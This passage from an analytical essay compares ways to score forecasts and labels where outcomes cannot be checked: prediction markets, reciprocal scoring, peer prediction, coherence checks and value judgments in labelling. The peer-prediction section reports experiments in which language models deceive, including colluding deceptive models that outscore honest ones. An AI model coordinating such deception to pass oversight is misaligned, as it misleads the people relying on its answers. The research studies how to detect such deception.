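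### Letting a later participant stand in for the truth

The two specialists ended up at 50% partly because neither would see the other's evidence. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a market in which participants arrive one at a time and see all earlier forecasts before making their own. After each forecast, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last forecast then replaces the outcome, on the reasoning that whoever made it has seen the most evidence.

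Participants earn money by moving the forecast closer to where it ends up. If the final forecast is r, someone who moved the market from q₀ to q receives

r ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀)).

A participant who moves the market's forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the market closes at 80% and loses 0.17 if it closes at 40%. If everyone repeats the opening forecast, nobody earns anything, whereas other schemes can reward such repetition. The last few participants receive a flat fee because too few people come after them to provide an independent check.

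A participant could still try to mislead later participants. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that this brings no benefit once enough later participants have evidence of their own. If each has a study that points the right way 70% of the time, their bound implies that 45 later participants are enough. With that many, the expected value of the final forecast, as the participant sees it, is less than one percentage point from their own credence, whatever they report.

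The proof assumes that participants share the same starting beliefs and that their evidence is independent given the truth. On contested questions, participants have often read the same few studies. Suppose five participants in a row have read the same study, which points to harm, and each mistakes the earlier forecasts for independent evidence. The first moves the market from 50% to 70%, and the fifth moves it to almost 99%. If the market closed at that price, the first four would all profit from their moves, even though the study justified only 70%.

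Lehmann describes a play-money experiment in which such a market estimated the share of black balls in an urn as accurately as an ordinary one. Participants each saw their own draws from the urn, which gave them the independent evidence that the theory requires. Many of them also failed a comprehension check and may have treated the market as an ordinary one.

### Reciprocal scoring, tested against outcomes

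Karger and colleagues designed a simpler scheme, reciprocal scoring, for questions such as the effect of a mask mandate. The organizer recruits forecasters with good records, divides them into two groups that don't communicate, and pays each person for predicting the other group's median forecast.

Karger and colleagues show how this could fail with an example in which three forecasters win a prize only if they all name the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. All three could enter zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable because a forecaster who departs from it alone loses the prize. The problem disappears if one forecaster always works hard and the other two know that somebody in the group does, because they can then win only by working hard too.

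The argument also requires all three to believe that hard work leads everyone to the same number. That belief is reasonable for next month's oil price, but less so for a contested question, on which people who have worked hard for years still disagree.

Forecasters may also keep quiet about evidence that the other group won't have, such as an article in a language few people read. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

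To test the scheme, Karger and colleagues paid 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June 2021, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. They told one group that the five most accurate forecasts would each win $100. A second group could win the same prize by coming closest to the forecasts of an expert panel of 17 superforecasters. A third was entered in a lottery unrelated to accuracy. Everyone gave a central forecast and four other values, ranging from one they thought the outcome had a 5% chance of falling below to one they thought it had a 95% chance of falling below.

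| Group | People | Median error, central forecast | Median error, all five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unscored | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Scored on outcomes | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on the panel's forecasts | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Panel of superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Lower numbers are better, and zero is the average error of the unscored group. That group's median is below zero because a few very bad forecasts raise the average. On the central forecast, people scored on the panel did as well as people scored on outcomes, and both did better than the unscored group. On all five numbers, people scored on outcomes did slightly but significantly better than those scored on the panel (p = 0.03). Both scored groups also spent longer on the survey, with medians of 44 minutes (panel) and 41 minutes (outcomes), against 37 for the unscored group.

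The measure that uses all five numbers is a poor test of calibration. It adds up the squared distances between each number and the actual value, so a forecaster minimizes the expected error by giving the same best guess five times. An honest forecaster who gives a suitably wide range has a higher expected error. The experiment therefore supports reciprocal scoring as a way to get good central estimates, but it doesn't show whether people's stated uncertainty was right.

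Karger and colleagues offered the superforecasters on the panel prizes for accuracy, based on the actual outcomes. The participants who predicted the panel's answers were therefore predicting people who had an incentive to be accurate. Lehmann observes that these participants may have trusted the panel's judgment over their own, which would make honest effort the obvious strategy. A question that never resolves has no outcome on which to base such prizes, so the two groups would be scored only against each other. The experiment didn't test that arrangement.

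### Thirteen policies without outcomes

The second study by Karger and colleagues scored two groups only against each other, on questions whose answers nobody can check. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year. They then estimated the number again, assuming that the government immediately adopted each of eleven policies, such as a federal mask mandate or a $20 billion vaccine prize, or either of two combinations of policies.

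The two teams ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. Their combined forecasts implied that a mask mandate would save about 30,000 lives in 2020, and that a mandate combined with mask distribution and a three-week stay-at-home order would save more than 40,000. Karger and colleagues treat the agreement as a sign that the method gives stable estimates. But both teams could read the same epidemiological models and news stories, and they would also have agreed if those sources were wrong.

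Only the forecasts that assumed no new policy can be compared with what happened. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the official count was just under 379,000, which was within the range the forecasters considered plausible. For 2021, the median forecast was about 110,000, but the count had reached about 317,000 by the end of September. A forecaster who predicted 317,000 for the whole year would have been too low but much closer to the truth than one who predicted the median, and would have earned less under reciprocal scoring.

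Later research partly supports the forecasters' policy estimates. Like the forecasters, it found little evidence for contact tracing or bans on large gatherings. The forecasters thought a stay-at-home order would save more lives than any other single policy, but several later studies found weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their question was stricter than most that American states imposed. These comparisons can only be rough, since nobody can observe what would have happened in 2020 if a policy had been adopted.

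In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 forecasters said they had always given their exact beliefs. The other seven said they had sometimes given answers that differed from their beliefs, by about 15% on average. Seven of 19 is a large share for a method meant to elicit honest credences, though their adjustments were modest.

### A large theory with little evidence

Lehmann concludes that nobody should yet rely on these mechanisms in science, policy or business, because the evidence that they work is "sparse and weak". Many of the experiments used participants who hardly did better than random guessing, so they had little knowledge for a better incentive to bring out. The mechanisms are also hard to explain, and people can't respond to an incentive they don't understand.

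Organizers often tell participants only that honest answers will earn them the most, without explaining the formula. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method". It works fairly well. In one set of experiments, people who had been told this claimed to recognize fewer names that the researchers had made up. But those experiments test the announcement, not the formula. The announcement may also be false, because honesty is the best strategy only if everyone else is honest and the theory's other assumptions hold.

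When people do understand the payments, they sometimes exploit them. Gao and colleagues had online workers play a simple peer-prediction game repeatedly while showing them what each combination of answers would pay. The players soon coordinated on false reports that paid better, while workers on a flat fee were more truthful. But answering honestly took no effort in this game, which favored the flat fee. When Baillon, Peker and van der Zee had participants work to get their evidence, those paid according to other people's answers put in more effort than those on a flat fee, but less than those betting on the true outcome.

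Lehmann argues that these schemes should be compared with simply asking people, because they are needed when there are no outcomes to score against. By that standard, the first experiment by Karger and colleagues is encouraging, but it is one experiment, and its panel members had good reason to be right.

### Peer prediction for language models

Training adjusts language models towards whatever scores well, so they don't need to understand a payment scheme. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to rank models and to train them.

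Their method gives each model's answer a score based on how much it helps a separate model, the "expert", to predict another model's answer. The expert first estimates the probability of the other answer without help, then again after reading the answer under evaluation. The score is

ln P(other answer | this answer) − ln P(other answer).

If reading the answer raises the expert's probability from 10% to 20%, the answer scores ln 2, or about 0.69. If it lowers the probability to 5%, the answer scores −0.69. The idea is that someone who has solved a hard problem can often guess what mistakes others will make, while someone who got it wrong can't help anyone predict the right solution. An answer the expert could have predicted anyway scores close to zero.

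In their training experiment, Qiu and colleagues damaged the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used peer-prediction scores to collect 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers and trained the model to prefer the high-scoring ones. The expert that produced the scores had only 135 million parameters. This training restored most of the lost accuracy, and it worked better than training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter model that had rated the answers directly.

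Qiu and colleagues also found that peer prediction detected deception more easily when the size gap between the expert and the models it evaluated was larger. Direct ratings were worse than random guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the size of the judge, while peer prediction still worked at size gaps of more than 100 times. They attribute this to a weak expert being unable to solve the problem alone. It has to rely on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more noticeably.

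The small expert is necessary. In another experiment, Qiu and colleagues measured the correlation between an answer's score and its correctness for models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

| Size of expert or judge (billions of parameters) | Peer prediction | Direct rating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 | −0.16 | 0.24 |

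With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones. All these correlations are low, partly because a continuous score can't correlate strongly with a right-or-wrong label. Qiu and colleagues recommend trying several experts on questions with known answers and keeping the one that does best. For a contested subject, a developer would have to choose an expert using settled questions and hope the choice carried over.

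All 37,079 questions in the main dataset came from exams and standard tests and had known answers, which Qiu and colleagues hid from the method and used only to check its results. The correlation between peer-prediction scores and accuracy was 0.82 in biology and 0.80 in mathematics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the method does better in science because models' starting beliefs differ less there. If so, the method should do badly on contested questions.

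The experiments also don't test calibration, because the models wrote out their reasoning and gave an answer with no probability attached.

### When everyone shares the mistake

All of these schemes depend on the truth being what people's answers have in common, but people can also share a prejudice or have read the same flawed study. Suppose the real chance that the additive is harmful is 20%, and a flawed study has convinced all but one member of a panel that it is 70%. That member has noticed the flaw and must decide what to report.

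| Report | Expected penalty if scored on outcomes | Penalty if scored on the panel |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.41 | 0 |

Scoring against the panel's forecasts penalizes the correction, even though it would improve the model's score on outcomes. A model trained on those forecasts would learn to output 70% and get a perfect score against the panel.

Karger and colleagues prove that reciprocal scoring encourages honest and careful forecasts in a model where each forecaster's evidence is the truth plus a random error with mean zero. If every error also included the same bias b, forecasters would expect the others to share it and would have no reason to correct it, so the median would settle at the truth plus b. Larger prizes would increase effort and make the estimate more precise, but they would not remove the bias.

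Karger and colleagues rely on choosing forecasters with good records, who should be less biased and should expect one another to be less biased too. But a good record is better evidence that forecasters are careful with numbers than that they are free of the assumptions educated people of their time and place share about immigration or virus research.

The truth serum protects dissenters better because it doesn't reward the majority as such, but it still can't distinguish a shared truth from a shared error. Lehmann notes that even the most elaborate mechanisms give the same scores if everybody reports the opposite of what they believe. By the same reasoning, the scores would not change if everybody sincerely believed the opposite of the truth, with the same pattern of agreement.

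In the method for language models, a shared error can score higher than a shared truth. If the participating models have all learned the same unusual misconception and the small expert hasn't, reading one model's answer might raise the probability the expert assigns to another model's answer from 10% to 90%. That scores ln 9, or about 2.2, while a familiar truth whose probability rises from 90% to 99% scores about 0.1.

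Qiu and colleagues told some of four models to deceive. A single deceptive model scored worse than the honest ones, but when two or three were deceptive, their answers scored better than the honest ones, at least with an expert of 7 billion parameters. Scoring with a much smaller expert was more resistant to deception, though the results were less clear when three of the four models were deceptive. Models that share a prejudice from similar training data can give the same biased answers without being told to.

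Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty stays nearly optimal when participants start from different beliefs, as long as there are enough participants and experts and all of them come from the same population. But a more varied group does not remove a bias in the population as a whole. A developer who thinks that virologists lean one way could score them against epidemiologists, but the choice of reference group would then determine which way the answers moved.

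### Insight or conformity in a tournament on extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how much the reference group can matter. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) describes how 170 people, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists, debated 59 questions about threats to humanity. They could win prizes for accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024 and 2030, and on some questions also for predicting their peers' forecasts. Superforecasters and specialists first worked separately, then joined mixed groups, and finally saw other groups' arguments. Most spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

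The two groups still disagreed in the last round. The median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median specialist gave 10.25%. Clancy estimates that the specialists' forecasts imply an annual risk of extinction 140 times as high as the superforecasters'. If forecasters were paid for predicting the other group's answers, a specialist who believed 10% would do best to report 4%, and a superforecaster would do best to more than double her number.

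One could try to settle such a dispute by trusting the people who predict others best. For example, the superforecasters who were most accurate about other people's forecasts might put the risk of human extinction at 0.4%, and the least accurate might put it at 7%. The difference could reflect insight, because people who can predict others' forecasts have probably understood their arguments. One tournament that Lehmann describes supports this reading, because crowd-based scores predicted later accuracy very well in it, but the other tournament doesn't.

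The same gap could appear without any insight. People tend to assume that others think as they do, which psychologists call the false-consensus effect. Suppose the group's median is 1% and everyone predicts that the median will match their own estimate. The person at 0.4% misses by 0.6 points and the person at 7% misses by 6. In a group with a median of 6%, the first would miss by 5.6 points and the second by 1. The ranking of the best predictors would reverse, although nobody had learned anything about extinction.

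A researcher could separate the two explanations by checking how well the same superforecasters predicted the answers of the specialists, whose median was higher. If those who answered 0.4% were also the best at predicting the specialists' larger numbers, they weren't just projecting their own view. That would show they understood the specialists' view, though the specialists could still be right.

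The questions that resolve in 2024 and 2030 offer a further check on whether forecasters who predict other people's answers well also predict events well. They can't provide this check for extinction. Lehmann lists catastrophic risks among the questions on which even a promise to pay for accuracy fails, because an expert who correctly warned of the catastrophe would not be around to collect, and only those who said it was unlikely could ever be paid.

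## Checking a model's probabilities against one another

Peer prediction scores an answer against other people's answers. A developer can also compare a model's answers with one another and look for contradictions, such as a 70% probability that a food additive is harmful and a 45% probability that it isn't.

### Betting against an incoherent model

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. For example, the probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 100%, and "A and B" can't be more likely than A alone.

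A model that broke these rules would lose money to a careful bettor. Suppose the model will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true, at a price equal to the probability it gives the claim. With the probabilities above, the bettor sells the model a "harmful" ticket for 70 cents and a "not harmful" ticket for 45 cents, collecting $1.15. Exactly one of the tickets pays out, so the bettor pays $1 and keeps 15 cents whether or not the additive is harmful.

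A bettor can also make a sure profit from a model that gives 20% to "the additive is harmful" and 30% to "the additive is harmful and regulators will ban it". The bettor buys a ticket on the first claim from the model for 20 cents and sells it a ticket on the second for 30.

| What happens | Ticket bought | Ticket sold | Bettor's gain, including the 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and banned | Receives $1 | Pays $1 | $0.10 |
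| Harmful but not banned | Receives $1 | Pays nothing | $1.10 |
| Not harmful | Receives nothing | Pays nothing | $0.10 |

A set of bets that guarantees a profit is called a Dutch book. Bruno de Finetti proved in the 1930s that a set of probabilities allows a Dutch book if and only if it is incoherent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) notes that larger stakes can make the profit as big as the bettor likes, so the profit alone doesn't measure how incoherent a model is. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, solve this by limiting the bettor's total stake to $1 and measuring the largest profit the bettor can then guarantee.

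In one of their examples, a model forecast a stock's return for the next day. It gave 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to "a small fall or a small rise", though the two parts add up to only 78.33%. A bettor who buys the two parts and sells the whole, staking a third of a dollar on each, gains 1.1 cents for certain. The smallest correction that makes the forecasts coherent is the same size, raising each part by 1.1 points and lowering the whole by 1.1 points.

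Andrews and Sarkar tested fifteen models on 100 such cases. The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 19.9 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models tended to have better Brier scores (rank correlation 0.91), though the Brier scores varied much less, from 0.197 to 0.216.

Coherence also depended on the prompt. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the prompt mentioned that the user's phone battery was at 70%, and almost perfectly coherent when one prompt asked about all fourteen events together. Because these checks don't need outcomes, Andrews and Sarkar could also test forecasts of returns two, five and ten years ahead. The guaranteed profit on those forecasts was 0.7 to 0.8 cents.

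### Do consistent models forecast better?

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested the link between consistency and accuracy on a wider range of questions. They took some questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and had a model write others from news articles. They then generated logically related questions and put them separately to forecasters built on eight models from 2024. Once the original questions had resolved, they compared the forecasters' consistency with their Brier scores.

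Two metrics measured inconsistency. The arbitrage metric is the profit that a bettor can guarantee against a market whose payments follow the logarithm of the probability. Giving 50% to a claim and 60% to its negation scores 0.01, the chosen threshold for a violation. Giving 89% and 1% is also ten points off but scores about 0.06, because this metric gives more weight to errors near 0% and 100%. The frequentist metric allows for noise by measuring how unusual the observed inconsistency would be for a hypothetical forecaster that runs a coherent simulation of the world many times and reports how often each event occurs.

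The table gives the correlation between the arbitrage metric and the Brier score. A positive number means that less consistent forecasters were also less accurate. The last column shows whether a forecaster could pass by answering 50% to everything.

| Check | Rule | Forecasting sites | News questions | Does 50% pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 | Yes |
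| Paraphrase | Two wordings of a claim get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 0.51 | 0.21 | Yes |
| And–or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.20 | 0.02 | Yes |
| And | P(A and B) is within the limits that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.68 | 0.54 | Yes |
| Or | P(A or B) is within the limits that P(A) and P(B) allow | 0.14 | −0.24 | Yes |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 0.20 | 0.63 | No |
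| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 | No |
| Double conditional | The same rule for three claims | 0.78 | 0.75 | No |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by how likely B is | 0.20 | −0.11 | Yes |

A forecaster that knows nothing can therefore pass seven of the ten checks. Results on the three it fails correlated most strongly with accuracy on the news questions, perhaps because passing them takes some grasp of how events are related. Results on negation, the simplest check, did not predict accuracy on those questions.

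The combined results of all ten checks correlated with Brier scores at 0.62 on the forecasting sites and 0.49 on the news questions. Part of this correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. Scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38, so the consistency checks added only a little. On the frequentist metric, the combined correlations were higher, at 0.85 and 0.66. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that later models might not follow the same pattern.

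### Making forecasts consistent

If inconsistent forecasters are less accurate, correcting their inconsistencies might make them more accurate. The two probabilities for the additive, 70% and 45%, add up to 115%, and the smallest correction that brings them to 100% takes 7.5 points off each. This improves the sum of the two Brier scores by about 0.011, whether or not the additive is harmful.

That guarantee applies only to the two scores together. The probability for "harmful" moved from 70% to 62.5%, so its score improves from 0.49 to 0.39 if the claim is false but worsens from 0.09 to 0.14 if it is true. A user who asked only that question may get a worse answer.

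Paleka and colleagues built a similar correction into a forecaster based on GPT-4o mini. For each question, it generated related ones and replaced its forecasts with the probabilities that the best bettor against it would use. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by using the reasoning behind the forecasts. GPT-5.1 searched the news and forecast a group of related events, then a smaller model read all of its reasoning and revised the probabilities together. On ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026, this improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced inconsistency by 82% to 90%. Making the smallest correction that removed all of the inconsistency improved the Brier score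 by only 2.8%. When the smaller model saw the probabilities without the reasoning, the score improved by 2.7%.

The smaller model learned from questions that had already resolved, so its accuracy came partly from an ordinary answer key. Chandak and colleagues also made forecasts more consistent overall by training on resolved news questions. Neither result shows that training for consistency alone can make a model more accurate on contested questions.

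### Predictable changes of mind

Probabilities should also be consistent over time. Suppose a model gives the additive a 60% chance of being harmful, and a new study is about to appear. The model can consistently expect the study to move it to 80% or 40% with equal chance, since the average is still 60%. But if it expects to be at 70% on average, it already has reason to say 70%. A rational forecaster's expected future probability equals its current one, a condition called the martingale property. If someone can predict from the model's current probability which way it will move on average, the model is making an error.

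He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether language models make this error as they reason. They fitted a line to many questions,

change in probability = M × starting probability + constant,

and used the slope M as the score. It should be zero. If M is 0.10, a claim that starts at 80% gains five points more, on average, than one that starts at 30%, so the model tends to reinforce whatever it first thought.

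They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting questions, on posts from r/ChangeMyView (a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds), and on predicting whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. GPT-4o estimated the probability expressed in each step, so the score measures how confident the text sounds. On small samples, its estimates agreed fairly well with those of two human raters (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72).

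With step-by-step reasoning, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions, 0.086 on paper reviews and 0.103 on r/ChangeMyView. In the forecasting debates, none of the scores differed significantly from zero.

He and colleagues found that higher scores were associated with less accurate forecasts. With step-by-step reasoning, a forecaster with a score of zero would have a Brier score slightly better than 0.25, which is what always answering 50% gets, while one with a score of 0.04 would have a Brier score worse than 0.25. They acknowledge that they didn't show the same link for paper reviews, and r/ChangeMyView has no outcomes to check the score against. The evidence that the score tracks accuracy therefore comes from questions that resolve.

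A model can also get a good score for the wrong reasons. A model that never changes its probabilities scores zero, however strong the evidence against them. A model that raises its probability for every claim by five points as it reasons also scores zero, because the constant in the formula accounts for the increase. He and colleagues suggest that developers could train models on the score, but this might reward models for failing to update on evidence.

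### Correcting one model with another

Kong and colleagues look for contradictions between two models, using a weak but calibrated one as the reference for a strong one. In their example, the strong model assigns a probability of 10% to half of the cases and 70% to the other half. This implies that 40% of the events will happen, which contradicts the reference's 50%.

With the Brier score, the smallest change that removes the contradiction raises the strong model's probabilities from 10% and 70% to 20% and 80%. If the reference is calibrated, half of the events happen, and this change improves the strong model's average Brier score by exactly 0.01, no matter how many of those events fall in each group.

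Kong and colleagues prove that such an improvement can be guaranteed only if the two models are not "mutually calibrated", meaning that no pattern of outcomes could make both calibrated. If the reference always gave a probability of 40%, there would be no contradiction, so the method would not change the strong model, even if 90% of the events happened.

If the reference is wrong and 40% of the events happen, as the strong model implied, adding ten points to the strong model's probabilities worsens its Brier score by 0.01. The two models' answers look the same whether the reference is right or wrong, so the reference serves as the answer key, supplying one number for the whole set of claims instead of a label for each. Kong and colleagues show that the method can tolerate some error in the reference, but only if the error is small compared with the disagreement between the models.

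In the experiments, the reference was a model that had only been pretrained on text, and the strong model was the version later trained to follow instructions. On one set of exam questions, the correction cut the calibration error of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 0.127 to 0.035. The error of the Llama model of the same size fell by a smaller proportion, from 0.253 to 0.134, because its reference was less informative about confidence.

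Kong and colleagues could use settled questions to check that the pretrained models were better calibrated. For contested claims, a developer would have to assume that a model's calibration on exam questions carries over. If it doesn't, the correction might only move the strong model towards whatever view was more common in the reference model's training text.

### Labels from the model's own consistency

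A developer could go further and let a model write its own answer key. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do this with an algorithm called Internal Coherence Maximization. It looks for the set of true-or-false labels with the highest score

U = α × (how well the model can predict each label from the others) − (number of contradictions),

where α sets the balance between the two parts. The algorithm begins with a few random labels, usually eight. It then picks a claim, gives it the label that the model finds most likely after seeing the others, and fixes any contradictions, such as two different answers to one question both being marked "true". It keeps the new label if U rises. Sometimes it also keeps one that lowers U, which helps it escape a bad start, but it does so less and less often as the search continues.

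Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the resulting labels and compared them with models trained on correct labels or on labels from human annotators.

| Task | Accuracy with the algorithm's labels | Accuracy with other labels |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Checking solutions to maths problems | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
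| Guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless answer | 68.0% | 65.5% (annotators' labels) |

People were only about 60% accurate on the blog posts, so their labels would have been poor training data for the skill the algorithm recovered. Wen and colleagues also used the algorithm to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with high-quality human labels, though it was worse at maths and coding.

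The algorithm can only find distinctions that the model already makes. When Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, the algorithm did no better than guessing, because nothing about a poem's quality indicates that preference.

On contested questions, the most salient distinction for a model may be political. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several such methods, including a relative of Wen and colleagues' algorithm that takes less compute. One test used PolitiFact statements labelled separately for accuracy and political leaning. Even when the prompt asked about accuracy, most methods sorted the statements by politics. Another test mixed maths solutions with political value judgments. A good method would give confident scores to the maths and middling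 scores to the value judgments, but none did so reliably.

The labels also don't record uncertainty. If the model gives a contested claim 60% and its negation 40%, the consistent labels are "true" for the claim and "false" for its negation. Training on them pushes the model towards 100% and 0%, as would training on labels from annotators who all vote "true" with a credence of 60%.

### Two models that both pass

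A model can pass every coherence test and still be badly wrong. For example, two models might disagree about the additive but agree that the next study has a 70% chance of giving the correct answer.

| Claim | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| The additive is harmful | 20% | 80% |
| The additive is not harmful | 80% | 20% |
| The study will point to harm | 38% | 62% |
| The additive is harmful and the study will point to harm | 14% | 56% |
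| The additive is harmful, if the study points to harm | 37% | 90% |
| The additive is harmful, if the study points the other way | 10% | 63% |

Each model's first two numbers add up to 100%. For Model A, a 38% chance of moving to 37% and a 62% chance of moving to 10% average out to 20%, where it started. The same calculation for Model B gives 80%. A bettor can't make a sure profit from either model's probabilities, and neither model's estimate is expected to rise or fall on average.

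Model A gives a 20% probability that the additive is harmful, and Model B gives 80%. If it is harmful, Model A's Brier score is 0.64 and Model B's is 0.04, and if it isn't, the scores are reversed. A bettor could buy a ticket that pays $1 if the additive is harmful from Model A for 20 cents and sell it to Model B for 80, but the 60-cent profit would show only that the models disagree. Kong and colleagues' method could settle the matter only if the developer first decided which model to trust. A coherent model could assign any probability from 0% to 100%, including 50%, the average of these two.

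The study helps somewhat because its result will be known. Over many similar claims, Model A expects 38% of studies to point to harm and Model B expects 62%, so the results would show which model was closer. But this comparison works only if the models agree about how reliable the studies are. A model that considers them no better than coin flips can predict 50% every time, whatever it thinks about additives.

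### Who chooses the questions?

A coherence test applies the same rules of probability to both sides of a dispute and doesn't depend on an annotator's acceptance threshold, but someone still has to choose which probabilities to compare. Andrews and Sarkar point out that their measure of incoherence can only stay the same or rise as they add events, so a model can look coherent because nobody asked the questions that would reveal its inconsistencies.

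The choice matters more if the developer corrects the model's answers. Suppose that a model gives 60% to a natural origin of COVID-19 and 40% to a laboratory origin, and that, as people often do, it gives a hypothesis more total weight when someone splits it into detailed scenarios. The developer then removes any excess over 100% by subtracting the same number of points from every answer.

| What the developer asks about | Natural origin, as stated | Laboratory origin, as stated | After correction |
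|---|---|---|---|
| Two hypotheses | 60% | 40% | 60% and 40% |
| Natural origin and four laboratory scenarios | 60% | 4 × 15% = 60% | 56% and 44% |
| Four natural scenarios and laboratory origin | 4 × 20% = 80% | 40% | 64% and 36% |

All three results are coherent, but the probability of a natural origin ranges from 56% to 64%. A developer could unintentionally cause such a difference by knowing more about one side's theories and writing more questions about them.

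Training for coherence also tends to preserve any leaning the model started with. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) argues that Internal Coherence Maximization, debate and some other forms of self-training all push a model toward the set of answers with the highest joint probability under the original pretrained model. These methods work when that model is already a good guide to the truth. If its training text favoured one side of a dispute, the most coherent set of answers may favour that side too.

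Yuan and colleagues' training gives roughly equal weight to three goals, which are to match outcomes, to be consistent, and to stay close to the original forecasts. The questions they generated had no outcomes, so only the last two goals applied to them. The same would be true of a contested claim. A model that began with 75% for such a claim and 35% for its negation would best meet those two goals by moving to 70% and 30%, so it would still favor the claim. Before the training, a user could have noticed a problem by asking the question both ways, but afterwards the two answers would add up to 100%.

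## Whether labels can be free of value judgments

Coherence training can preserve a leaning that a model picked up from its labels. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether a scientist can accept a hypothesis without making a value judgment. An annotator who marks a claim "true" is in much the same position, which raises a similar question about whether a developer could get labels with no leaning.

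A useful example is the claim that dioxin, a toxic by-product of burning waste and of some industrial processes, raises people's risk of cancer at the low doses found in the environment. Douglas (2000) examined the evidence for this claim in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. The credences below are invented, but the evidence is real and described as it stood in 2000.

### Rudner's argument and the hard label

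Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought the usual arguments that science involves value judgments were weak. Some pointed out, for example, that scientists choose which problems to study, or that they have feelings like everyone else. Defenders of value-free science could reply that scientists choose a problem before the science starts, and that good scientists try to keep their feelings out of their work.

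Rudner's own argument concerns accepting and rejecting hypotheses, which is an unavoidable part of science. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist has to decide when the evidence is strong enough. He argued that this decision depends on "how serious a mistake would be". A scientist who is 97% sure might accept that a batch of belt buckles is sound, but not that a drug is free of a lethal dose of poison. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had put the question that way. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

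Suppose an annotator is 35% confident in the claim about dioxin. She marks it "true" if she thinks missing a carcinogen is three times as bad as a false alarm (a threshold of 25%), and "false" if she thinks the two are equally bad (50%). Rudner's argument arguably fits her better than it fits scientists, because she has to choose one of two labels, while they can wait for more evidence.

### Jeffrey's reply

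Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, drew the opposite conclusion from Rudner's argument. Jeffrey argued that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all. They should report probabilities and let other people decide what to do.

His example is a batch of polio vaccine that a laboratory has tested for live virus. A physician wants to give it to children and a veterinarian wants to give it to pet monkeys. The hypothesis that the batch is free of live virus contains nothing about who will receive it, so no single decision to accept or reject it can suit both. Using the stricter standard for everyone doesn't help, because the veterinarian would then throw away vaccine that was safe enough for monkeys. If the laboratory reports a probability, each can apply their own standard.

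Jeffrey's point is even stronger for a chatbot, which has many more kinds of user than a vaccine laboratory. A parent who can easily avoid some dioxin might do so if the risk is at least 10% likely to be real. A regulator might want 40% before imposing costly rules, and a court might want more than 50%. All three can compare an estimate of 35% with their own thresholds, but a model trained on a hard label would give them an answer near 100% or near 0%.

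With credences as labels, the annotator writes "35%" whatever her acceptance threshold.

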